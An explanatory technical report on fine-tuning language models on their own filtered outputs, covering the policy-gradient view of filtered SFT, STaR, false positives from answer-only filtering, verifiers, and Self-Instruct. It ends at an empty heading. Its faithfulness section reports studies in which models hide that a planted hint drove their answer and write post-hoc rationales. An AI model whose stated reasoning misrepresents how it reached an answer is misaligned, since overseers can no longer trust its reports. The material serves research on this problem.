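# Off-policy self-training: fine-tuning language models on their own filtered outputs

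## How a model can learn from its own outputs

Off-policy self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model using text it wrote itself. The model answers a large set of prompts, a filter discards the poor answers, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. They usually then repeat the procedure with the improved model. Developers use these methods largely because good human-written answers are scarce and expensive, particularly for hard problems, whereas checking an answer can be easy. For example, a program can compare a solution's last line with an answer key or run a piece of code against its tests.

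A model fine-tuned on its own answers trains only on text it could already produce, so any improvement must come from the filter. The mathematics behind this improvement is short, and it also shows where the method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Policy, loss and loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a complete output $y$ for a prompt $x$:

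$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a system learns from rewards for its actions, such a distribution over actions is called a *policy*, and the term is now also used for language models. A *trajectory* is one complete output, including any reasoning or tool calls before the final answer.

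Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target texts. For a dataset $D$ of prompts and targets it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A target token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01, so the least likely tokens add the most. The formula is the same whether a person, a stronger model or the model being trained wrote the target.

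In one round of self-training, developers sample several outputs per prompt from the current model and keep those that pass a filter, which may be an answer key, a program test, a reward model that scores outputs, or another model acting as judge. SFT on the accepted outputs produces a new model, which generates the samples for the next round. Versions differ in where each round of training starts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early method for learning to reason from correct final answers, restarts from the original pretrained model every time to avoid overfitting. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) does the same, while *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) continues from the latest model. *CUA-Master* (2026) still uses this loop to train agents that operate a computer. It restarts SFT from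 the same base model each round, adds the new verified trajectories to the old ones, and uses RL for the final stage.

### Older forms of the idea

Self-training is much older than language models. In 1965 Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that learned from its own output instead of a teacher's, and showed that it never quite becomes the optimal detector but performs almost as well in any practical case. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to ambiguous words. One test was to separate living plants from factories in 7,538 uses of "plant". Yarowsky trained a classifier on the 188 uses that also contained "life" or "manufacturing", had it label the rest, kept the labels above a probability threshold and retrained, repeating the process several times. Accuracy in tests exceeded 96%. The threshold is essential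 because a classifier that accepts all of its own labels at once ends up performing exactly as before, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training*. The closest precursor to the current loop is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself. A slow tree search, the expert, searches ahead from positions in those games to find stronger moves. The apprentice trains to imitate these moves and then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. The language-model versions replace the tree search with sampling many answers and keeping the good ones.

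### What the filter teaches

Let $F(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts output $y$ and 0 if it does not. The expected reward on a prompt is then the chance that a sampled output passes:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, F(x,y)$$

To raise $J$, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases it fastest. The filter does not depend on $\theta$, and the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. So

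$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, F(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. Rejected samples contribute zero, which leaves the sum of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the accepted samples. SFT on those samples moves the weights in this same direction. RL researchers call the formula the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses it. Zelikman and colleagues derived the same correspondence for their answer-key filter.

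Dividing by the number of accepted samples instead of all samples changes only the step size when there is a single prompt, but the relative weight of each prompt matters when there are several. Easy prompts yield more accepted answers and so have more influence on the update, as the expected-reward formula requires. A pipeline that keeps the same number of answers per prompt gives hard prompts more influence than the formula does, which may well be what its designers want.

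If the filter accepts everything, the sum becomes the gradient of the total probability of all outputs. That total is always 1, so the gradient is zero, and on average a model learns nothing from its own unfiltered samples. In practice, training on them can make the model worse. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and ran SFT on the same model without a filter. At every practical learning rate, its score on an instruction-following test fell. The researchers suggest that any finite batch differs a little from the distribution it was sampled from, so the first update changes the model slightly, and after that the data no longer match the model's current distribution.

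### After the first gradient step

That drift affects filtered data too. Write $\mu$ for the sampler, the model as it was when it produced the batch. At the first gradient step $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$ are identical and the identity above holds. After that step the weights have changed and the batch has not, so SFT follows

$$\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, F(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with the old probabilities in front where the policy gradient needs the current ones. Training is *on-policy* when the outputs come from the current model, under the prompt it trains on, and *off-policy* when they come from any other distribution. Gulcehre and colleagues likewise observe that their filtered update resembles an online policy gradient at the beginning of training, while the model is still close to its sampler. Methods that restart from the base model lose even this. From the second round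 on, the data come from the previous round's model and the training starts from another one, so not a single step is on-policy.

Multiplying each sample's contribution by the importance weight $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ would correct the mismatch, because it replaces the old probability with the current one. For example, if an accepted answer had probability 0.02 at sampling time and has probability 0.06 now, the current model would generate it three times as often, so it receives a weight of 3.

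The ratio for a whole output has high variance because it is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. A few samples can then outweigh the rest of the batch. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) discusses the usual remedy of truncating the ratio, for instance at 1, which makes updates steadier but introduces some bias.

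Most self-training pipelines leave the weight out altogether, and there is a reason why this works as well as it does. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Putting $\pi_\theta/\mu$ in place of $u$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, F(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The sum on the right is the SFT objective on accepted samples. Increasing it raises a lower bound on the expected reward, even when the data are stale. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument for filtered data in general. They also propose a weighted variant with a tighter bound, which they found competitive with more advanced RL algorithms. The original bound equals the expected reward only where the model and the sampler agree, and it loosens as they diverge (*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

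Omitting the weight also limits how far the model can move. Unweighted SFT has a fixed target, the sampler's own distribution with the rejected outputs removed, and once the model matches it there is nothing more to learn from the batch. Le Roux and colleagues contrast this with keeping rejected outputs in the data with a reward of −1 and no weights. That objective has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the probability of any one rejected output approaches zero. In their tests on grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell substantially as such training became more off-policy. Discarding the rejected outputs avoids this decline, but it wastes the computation that produced them and keeps the model close to its earlier version until a new batch is sampled.

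The main reason not to resample before every step is the compute it requires. Singh and colleagues say they chose to keep the sampler fixed because separating data collection from training makes the method easier to run on large models.

### How self-generated data becomes off-policy

One reason a model's own outputs become off-policy is that the model changes during training while the data stay fixed. How much this matters depends on how stale the data get. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared SFT on samples from the initial model only with SFT on samples drawn afresh from the current model at the start of each epoch, or pass through the training data. The model trained only on the initial samples lost much of its ability on other tasks. The model trained on fresh samples lost little or nothing, and on the target task it did at least about as well as a model given ordinary SFT. The paper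 calls the refreshed data "approximately on-policy", which is fair because even RL systems often generate data in a separate process that lags behind the model being trained.

Training data is off-policy from the start when the model generates it with extra context that training leaves out. Suppose the model answers a prompt $x$ with some helpful text $c$ added, and training then pairs the answer $y$ with $x$ alone. The samples come from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ while the update concerns $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the two differ even when the weights are the same. On problems the model failed, STaR includes the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, then omits the hint from the training example. When the purpose is to make the model behave without the added text as it does with it, the technique is called *context distillation*. An importance weight would defeat the purpose of the hint,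 because it would almost remove good answers that the model rarely produces without it. If a good answer has probability 0.3 with the hint and 0.001 without it, its weight is 1/300.

The remaining route is rewriting, in which the model or another editor revises an answer before training. The final text is then no longer a sample from the model under the original prompt, and it may contain a sentence that the model would almost never have produced at that point. Even computing an importance weight is hard here, because many different drafts could have led to the same revision.

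Sources disagree on whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a model's own outputs is on-policy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses "On-Policy SFT" for an algorithm that samples from a snapshot of the current model, filters the samples with a length limit and fine-tunes on the rest. Thinking Machines also uses "on-policy" for SFT data that a model sampled from itself. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classifies SFT as off-policy even when an earlier version of the model wrote the data. From here on, this report applies the terms based on the sampling, not the loss. SFT is on-policy if each update uses fresh samples from the current model, drawn under the training prompt. A round that samples once and then trains for many steps is off-policy self-training, even if its source calls it on-policy.

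### Several rounds, worked through

Suppose a model answers mathematics problems in three styles. It gives a bare answer 50% of the time, a worked solution 30% of the time, and a worked solution followed by a check 20% of the time. The filter accepts 20% of bare answers, 60% of worked ones and 90% of checked ones. Out of 100 samples, 10 bare, 18 worked and 18 checked answers pass on average, for a total of 46. A model that fits this set perfectly will give bare answers about 22% of the time and use each of the other two styles about 39% of the time.

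In general, if $p_0(k)$ is the original probability of style $k$ and $a(k)$ its acceptance rate, one round gives a probability proportional to $p_0(k)\,a(k)$. This is the result that Singh and colleagues obtain for an ideal fit with non-negative rewards. The next round starts from these probabilities and multiplies by $a(k)$ again. The normalising constant is the same for every style, so it drops out of the comparison, and after $n$ rounds

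$$p_n(k) = \frac{p_0(k)\, a(k)^n}{\sum_j p_0(j)\, a(j)^n}$$

| Round | Bare | Worked | Checked | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The rule assumes that, within a style, the model cannot distinguish answers that will pass from those that will fail. If it could learn which individual outputs pass the filter, fitting the filtered data perfectly once would remove every failure, and later rounds would change nothing. Real models fall between these two cases. They can memorise which outputs pass on training problems, but on new problems they have to rely on broader tendencies such as style.

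The share of accepted answers rises quickly and then levels off below 0.9, the acceptance rate of the best style. Each round's gain equals the variance of the acceptance rates across the model's answers, divided by their mean. At the start this is 0.078/0.46, or 0.17. The improvement therefore depends on variety among the answers, and it also reduces that variety, though not immediately. The chance that two random answers share a style first falls from 0.38 to 0.35 after one round, because the bare style was too common at the start. It then rises to 0.46 after two rounds and 0.95 after ten. The worked style eventually becomes rare even though its acceptance rate stays the same, because the checked style passes the filter one and a half times as often and that factor compounds every round.

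*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for a loop in which a user picks a favourite from several samples and the next model trains only on the picks. Each round raises the expected reward by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance, and the variance shrinks to zero. In the limit of many samples per pick, $n$ rounds give the same distribution as a single run of RL with a penalty of strength $1/n$ on departures from the starting model, so each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The loop converges to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. If two styles tied for the highest reward, both would survive in their original proportions.

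## STaR: learning from reasoning that reaches the right answer

By 2022, researchers knew that language models often answer better when they first write out their intermediate reasoning, called a *rationale* or *chain of thought*. Training a model to do this seemed to require a large set of rationales. Having people write them was expensive, and programs could generate them from templates only for tasks whose general solution was already known. Few-shot prompting, which places a few worked examples in the prompt, avoided the need for a large set, but it usually scored well below a model fine-tuned to predict the answers directly. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs only about ten written rationales and a large set of questions with known answers. The model writes the other rationales itself, and Zelikman and colleagues train it on those that end in the right answer.

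### The algorithm, line by line

STaR starts with a pretrained model $M$, a dataset of problems $x$ with correct answers $y$, and the few-shot examples. Each round has five steps:

1. The latest model (in the first round, $M$ itself) receives the few-shot examples followed by a problem, and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. It tries the problem again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.
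3. If the answer from step 1 matches the key, the problem and its rationale enter the training set.
4. If step 1 failed but the hinted attempt reached the right answer, the hinted rationale enters the training set and the hint is left out.
5. Developers fine-tune the original $M$ on this set, and the result generates the next round's rationales.

Steps 2 and 4 together are *rationalization*, which is optional. The rounds continue until performance stops improving.

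The model decodes greedily in step 1, always choosing the most probable next token, so it makes one attempt at each problem, whereas the policy gradient that STaR approximates averages over random samples. Greedy decoding makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which rationales the model generates.

Because step 5 returns to $M$, a bad habit from one round can carry over only through the rationales it produced. The first round of fine-tuning takes 40 gradient steps, and the number grows by 20% each round. In one experiment it reached 7,912 by round 30, and the researchers capped it there.

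### Getting past unsolved problems

Without rationalization, STaR eventually stalls. Problems the model gets wrong add nothing to the training set, so once the model stops solving new ones, each round trains on mostly the same data as the last. Greedy decoding can make this worse, because a model that would solve a problem in one of five random attempts may still get it wrong every time it decodes greedily.

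Rationalization gives the model the correct answer to each of these problems as a hint, so the model can reason backwards from it. The hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option on a multiple-choice question, or the final answer in parentheses after a word problem.

Probability theory explains why this might work. Write $r$ for a rationale. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

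The right-hand side is the filtering rule from the three-style example, which multiplies the original probability by the chance of passing and rescales the result. An ideal hint would therefore produce the same mix of rationales as filtering unlimited random samples. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, filtering needs about 1,000 samples for each accepted rationale, but an ideal hint would need only one.

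A real hinted model does not compute this formula, however. It writes a likely continuation of a prompt that contains the answer, which may be a proper derivation or just a plausible defence of the given answer. Either way, the rationale is sampled with the answer in the prompt and then used for training without it, so it is off-policy from the start. Zelikman and colleagues likewise describe rationalization as an off-policy estimate that uses the hinted model to propose samples. They also suggest that the model at first learns more from each hinted rationale than from each unhinted one, because it already gave high probability to its unhinted greedy outputs.

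### What GPT-J learned

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five-option questions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, few-shot with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
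| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers | 73.0 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came within half a percentage point of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. That gap is about six of the 1,221 test questions.

The gain depends heavily on whether the prompts include the few-shot examples during fine-tuning. These STaR models had the examples during both fine-tuning and sampling. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of fine-tuning, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, hardly better than fine-tuning on answers alone, and 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore added nine points in this set-up, compared with less than four when fine-tuning included the examples.

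Rationalization did little on GSM8K, probably because the model could rarely construct a calculation for the problems it had failed, even when given the answer. Hints added rationales for only 1.2% of the dataset, although the model had failed about 71% of it. In the final CommonsenseQA run, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided, and hints added rationales for another 8.5%, or roughly two in five of the questions it had failed.

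In the arithmetic experiment, the model added two numbers of up to five digits each, working column by column on a scratchpad. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. Without it, the model generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next. In a further run that added longer numbers from about round 20, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had not trained on sums of those lengths.

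STaR does need a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Filtering by the final answer works well when bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. On addition problems, a faulty scratchpad almost always produces a wrong sum, so the filter removes it. The filter is less reliable on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right 20% of the time and simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, are right about 30% of the time.

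Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. Out of 100 questions, it gets 40 right from knowledge and $60 \times 0.2 = 12$ by luck. All 52 pass the filter, so about 23% of the accepted rationales come from lucky guesses. With two options the share would be 43%, and with 1,000 possible answers it would be 0.15%. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions yield many poor rationales. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes the same problem with multiple-choice medical questions, where completely illogical reasoning could still end in the correct letter.

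Extra sampling can increase the share of lucky guesses. If the model tries each question ten times and developers keep one correct answer per question, a guesser succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. About 54 guessed questions then pass the filter alongside the 40 known ones, so lucky guesses make up 57% of the training set. Keeping every correct sample would hold the share at 23%, but it would not remove the guessed questions.

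This fits what happened when Zelikman and colleagues replaced hints with more sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more common. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the model reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning much more often, and training on these samples produced worse models than training on greedy samples alone. On arithmetic, the scratchpads became meaningless and progress stopped. Several later extensions nonetheless draw multiple samples and omit rationalization, according to *AdaSTaR* (2025), which changes how STaR selects its training problems. Extra sampling is safer on problems with many possible answers.

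Some accepted rationales are strange. For a question about where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote that "Squirrels are not small dogs" and correctly answered "tree". Another question was about where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the listed answer was "train station". The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station". This happened in experiments that left some hints in the training examples, and the model appeared to have learned that the final answer always matches the hint, whatever the rationale supports.

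Even so, the average rationale probably improved. The researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one ($p = 0.039$). They also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of getting good rationales from people.

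Checking only the final answer also does not control the style of the rationales. Over successive rounds, they drifted away from the original examples. Including those examples in every sampling prompt greatly reduced the drift, but it makes the prompts longer, and the ten original rationales may constrain all the later ones.

### How often flawed reasoning passes

A later study, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured the problem on harder mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with correct final answers, they found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The definition of an error was broad and included missing justifications. The researchers also discarded about 30% of all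 the solutions examined because the annotators did not agree on them. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but every model made more such errors on harder problems.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check solutions and found the same trend with difficulty, even though the annotators could overlook minor slips. Spending more computation on sampling or search did not remove the flawed solutions. Specialisation mattered more than size. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false-positive rate than a general model with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. The researchers argue that a self-training loop would collect these flawed solutions and mainly learn answers from them, but they did not test this by training a model.

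Random guessing cannot account for these rates, since most of the problems have too many possible answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, propose that models often have access to the answer without deriving it. They studied a Qwen3-4B model they had trained by RL to produce correct final answers, the same criterion STaR uses to filter solutions. In some solutions, the model made several confused attempts and then abruptly wrote the right result. The researchers call this jump a miracle step.

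To test the idea, they made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Across four benchmarks, this list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On one benchmark, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. The list included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, against 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The researchers think that memorisation from pretraining is a significant cause, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

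Stronger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because every correct answer from the small model rested on bad reasoning, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

Filtering on the final answer also discards useful reasoning. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. It found that traces with wrong answers still taught the model to break problems down, check intermediate results and correct itself. Filtering had mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,000 tokens to 8,000. The model trained only on correct traces largely failed to adjust its effort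 to a problem's difficulty.

### Repairs

One response is to learn from the rejected solutions. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, train the generator on correct solutions as before, and also train a second model, the verifier, on correct and incorrect ones. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The verifier $V$ starts as a copy of a fine-tuned model $G$ and scores a solution by

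$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely $V$ stays to $G$. Training pushes this score up for a correct solution relative to an incorrect one for the same problem. When the system is in use, the generator writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks one by its likelihood under $V$.

With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR improved accuracy over earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in coding. Part of its advantage over STaR comes from extra computation at test time, because V-STaR chose the best of 64 candidates while STaR generated only one. But V-STaR also beat a verifier that was trained on one model's samples and chose from the same 64 candidates.

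V-STaR does less to reduce false positives. Its verifier's labels come from the same answer keys and program tests, so a solution that passes by luck is still labeled correct. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier as an additional filter during training, keeping the 8 highest-scoring of 64 samples per coding problem, and saw no substantial gain.

A more direct approach is to score each step. A model trained to do this is a *process reward model*, and the usual obstacle is the cost of having people label steps. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, generate the labels by tree search. From each partial solution the model tries several continuations, and a step counts as correct if some path from it reaches the right answer. The value $v_k$ of a solution after $k$ steps starts at $v_0 = 0$ and then follows

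$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} + \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\, c_k,\; 0\right)$$

where $c_k$ is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and $m_k$ is the smallest number of steps still needed. In a correct three-step solution the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. If the second step is wrong, two steps are still needed and the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9. A model trained to predict these values guides the next search, and the policy trains on the solutions that the search finds.

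After two rounds, the search-based method averaged 2 to 3 points higher across three benchmarks than the answer-only filtering of Singh and colleagues, for each of three starting models. On MATH, it led by less than a point on two of the models and trailed by two points on the third, even though the training questions were mainly mathematical. One model, already specialised in mathematics, fell from 29.3% before self-training to 24.4% after it. The step labels also have the original weakness, because a wrong step passes if the model can recover from it or jump to a memorised answer.

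Mang and colleagues avoid this by scoring reasoning against a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model learned to apply them. In RL from the same base model, replacing the answer-only reward with this score cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is the best evidence here that rewarding answers alone limits a model, although it comes from RL, not filtered fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of the rubrics from the value of Gemini's help. Gemini also judged the final solutions, but a manual check found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

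Quiet-STaR (2024) removes the need for an answer key. The model writes short rationales throughout ordinary text, and training reinforces those that make the following words easier to predict.

### Does the rationale explain the answer?

A sound rationale may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and checking the answer against a key does not test faithfulness. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could reach an answer immediately and then write a justification for it.

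The paper connects this to bias. If a stereotype helps predict the answers in a dataset, STaR will reinforce it, and rationalization may draw out biased answers that the model would not otherwise have given. In a few examples where gender was irrelevant, such as where a woman might store her sunglasses, the rationales did not rely on gender. That is only mildly reassuring, since a model could choose an answer for biased reasons and still write an unbiased rationale.

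Answer filtering may also favour unfaithful reasoning in some cases. Suppose a model writes a faulty chain of thought but can get the right answer without it. It can follow the chain to a wrong answer, or disregard it and give the right one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a study of answers that models settle on before they reason, observes that the second behaviour may be preferable but is unfaithful. Filtering by answer keeps the second output and discards the first, so a model trained on the filtered outputs gets practice at ignoring its own reasoning.

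Models trained since then still produce unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers slipped an answer into the prompt as a hint. Models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models answering paired variants of yes-or-no questions with no planted hint. They often favoured "yes" or "no" across a group of questions and wrote reasoning to match. These models had been through many kinds of training, so the results do not show how much answer filtering contributed to the behaviour.

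Rationalization is easier to study, because researchers can compare the same text with and without the answer in the prompt. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, use entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. For a rationale of $T$ tokens, they compute

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\Big]$$

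where $H$ is the entropy given the text so far, first without the answer and then with it. If two next words are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If the answer shifts the odds to 90:10, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so that token contributes 0.53. A high average means that the answer steered the writing throughout. The paper argues that a model trained on such text learns a confident, linear style suited to a known destination, and that this style fails on unfamiliar problems.

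In tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made the answer's words rarer in the rationale but increased $A$. Peng and colleagues suggest that avoiding an answer requires keeping track of it. They got better results by having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then expand it. Models trained on these rationales scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on rationales written under the instruction to hide the answer. The answer is still in the prompt while the model writes both the outline and the rationale, so the mismatch is smaller but remains. On-policy self-distillation, a later use of the same hint, has the model write without the answer and shows the answer only to the copy that scores the attempt.

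## Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI: models that write their own lessons

In STaR, the model writes its own reasoning, but people still supply the questions and the answer key. Most requests to an assistant, such as drafting an email or planning a trip, have no answer key. In 2022, researchers usually taught models to follow such instructions using human-written examples, which were expensive to collect and mostly covered tasks already popular in language research. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the model write the tasks as well as the answers. Without an answer key, any improvement has to come from something other than checking answers.

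### Generating the tasks

Self-Instruct starts with a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one example. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model reads eight instructions from the pool, normally six human-written ones and two of its own, and continues the list with new instructions.
2. It decides whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
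3. It writes examples of the task. For most tasks it writes an input and then the output (*input-first*). For classification tasks it lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one (*output-first*).
4. A filter removes near-copies and malformed examples, and the rest join the pool.

The output-first order corrects a bias. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, a model that wrote the input first usually produced a grammatical sentence, so most examples had the same label.

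The filter compares instructions using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. "Write a story about a dog" and "Write a story about a cat" share five of their six words in order and score 0.83, so only one of them could enter the pool. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, examples that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input, but no rule checks whether an answer is correct.

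Finally, developers fine-tune the original model on the pool, varying the prompt layout so that the model does not depend on one format. The weights change only in this step, after the pool has grown over many rounds.

### What GPT-3 gained

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One of the researchers then checked a random example for each of 200 instructions:

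| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

Nearly half of the examples therefore had a fault, usually in the answer. Training on the examples still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The score is again ROUGE-L, but here it is out of 100 and measured against reference answers. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained from GPT-3 on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

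The low starting point explains much of this gain. The original GPT-3 usually responded with irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. Even an example with a wrong answer can teach a model to respond to the instruction in the right format and then stop. On this benchmark, the gains levelled off after only a few hundred instructions, which suggests the model was mostly learning a format.

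A second test used 252 new instructions for practical tasks such as writing emails and programs. Performance on this test improved with more training instructions up to about 16,000, then almost stopped improving. When answers with minor errors counted as acceptable, the model came within 5 percentage points of the early InstructGPT. The paper's authors who wrote the test instructions also judged the answers, but they did not know which model had produced each one.

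GPT-3 improved by learning to do without worked examples what it could already do with them. When it generated its answers, its prompt included several worked examples from the seed tasks, and those examples were absent during training. Wang and colleagues likewise note that their method can be seen as distilling a model's knowledge into itself. The filter cannot explain the gains, because it ignores correctness, and on average a model learns nothing from its own unfiltered samples when they are generated under the training prompt.

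### Why Alpaca is not self-training

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seed tasks and a simplified version of the pipeline to generate 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then fine-tuned Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. OpenAI had already used human demonstrations and feedback to make text-davinci-003 follow instructions, so Alpaca indirectly benefited from that human work. The training data are off-policy, but this is distillation from a stronger model rather than self-training, because LLaMA did not write the examples.

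Distilling text-davinci-003 into Alpaca cost less than $500 for the data and less than $100 for the training. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Alpaca also learned to give short answers like its teacher's, and it seemed to make up facts more often.

Wang and colleagues kept the tasks in their dataset but had a stronger model, a later InstructGPT, rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the rewritten answers did 10% better in human evaluation than GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own answers.

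### Context distillation

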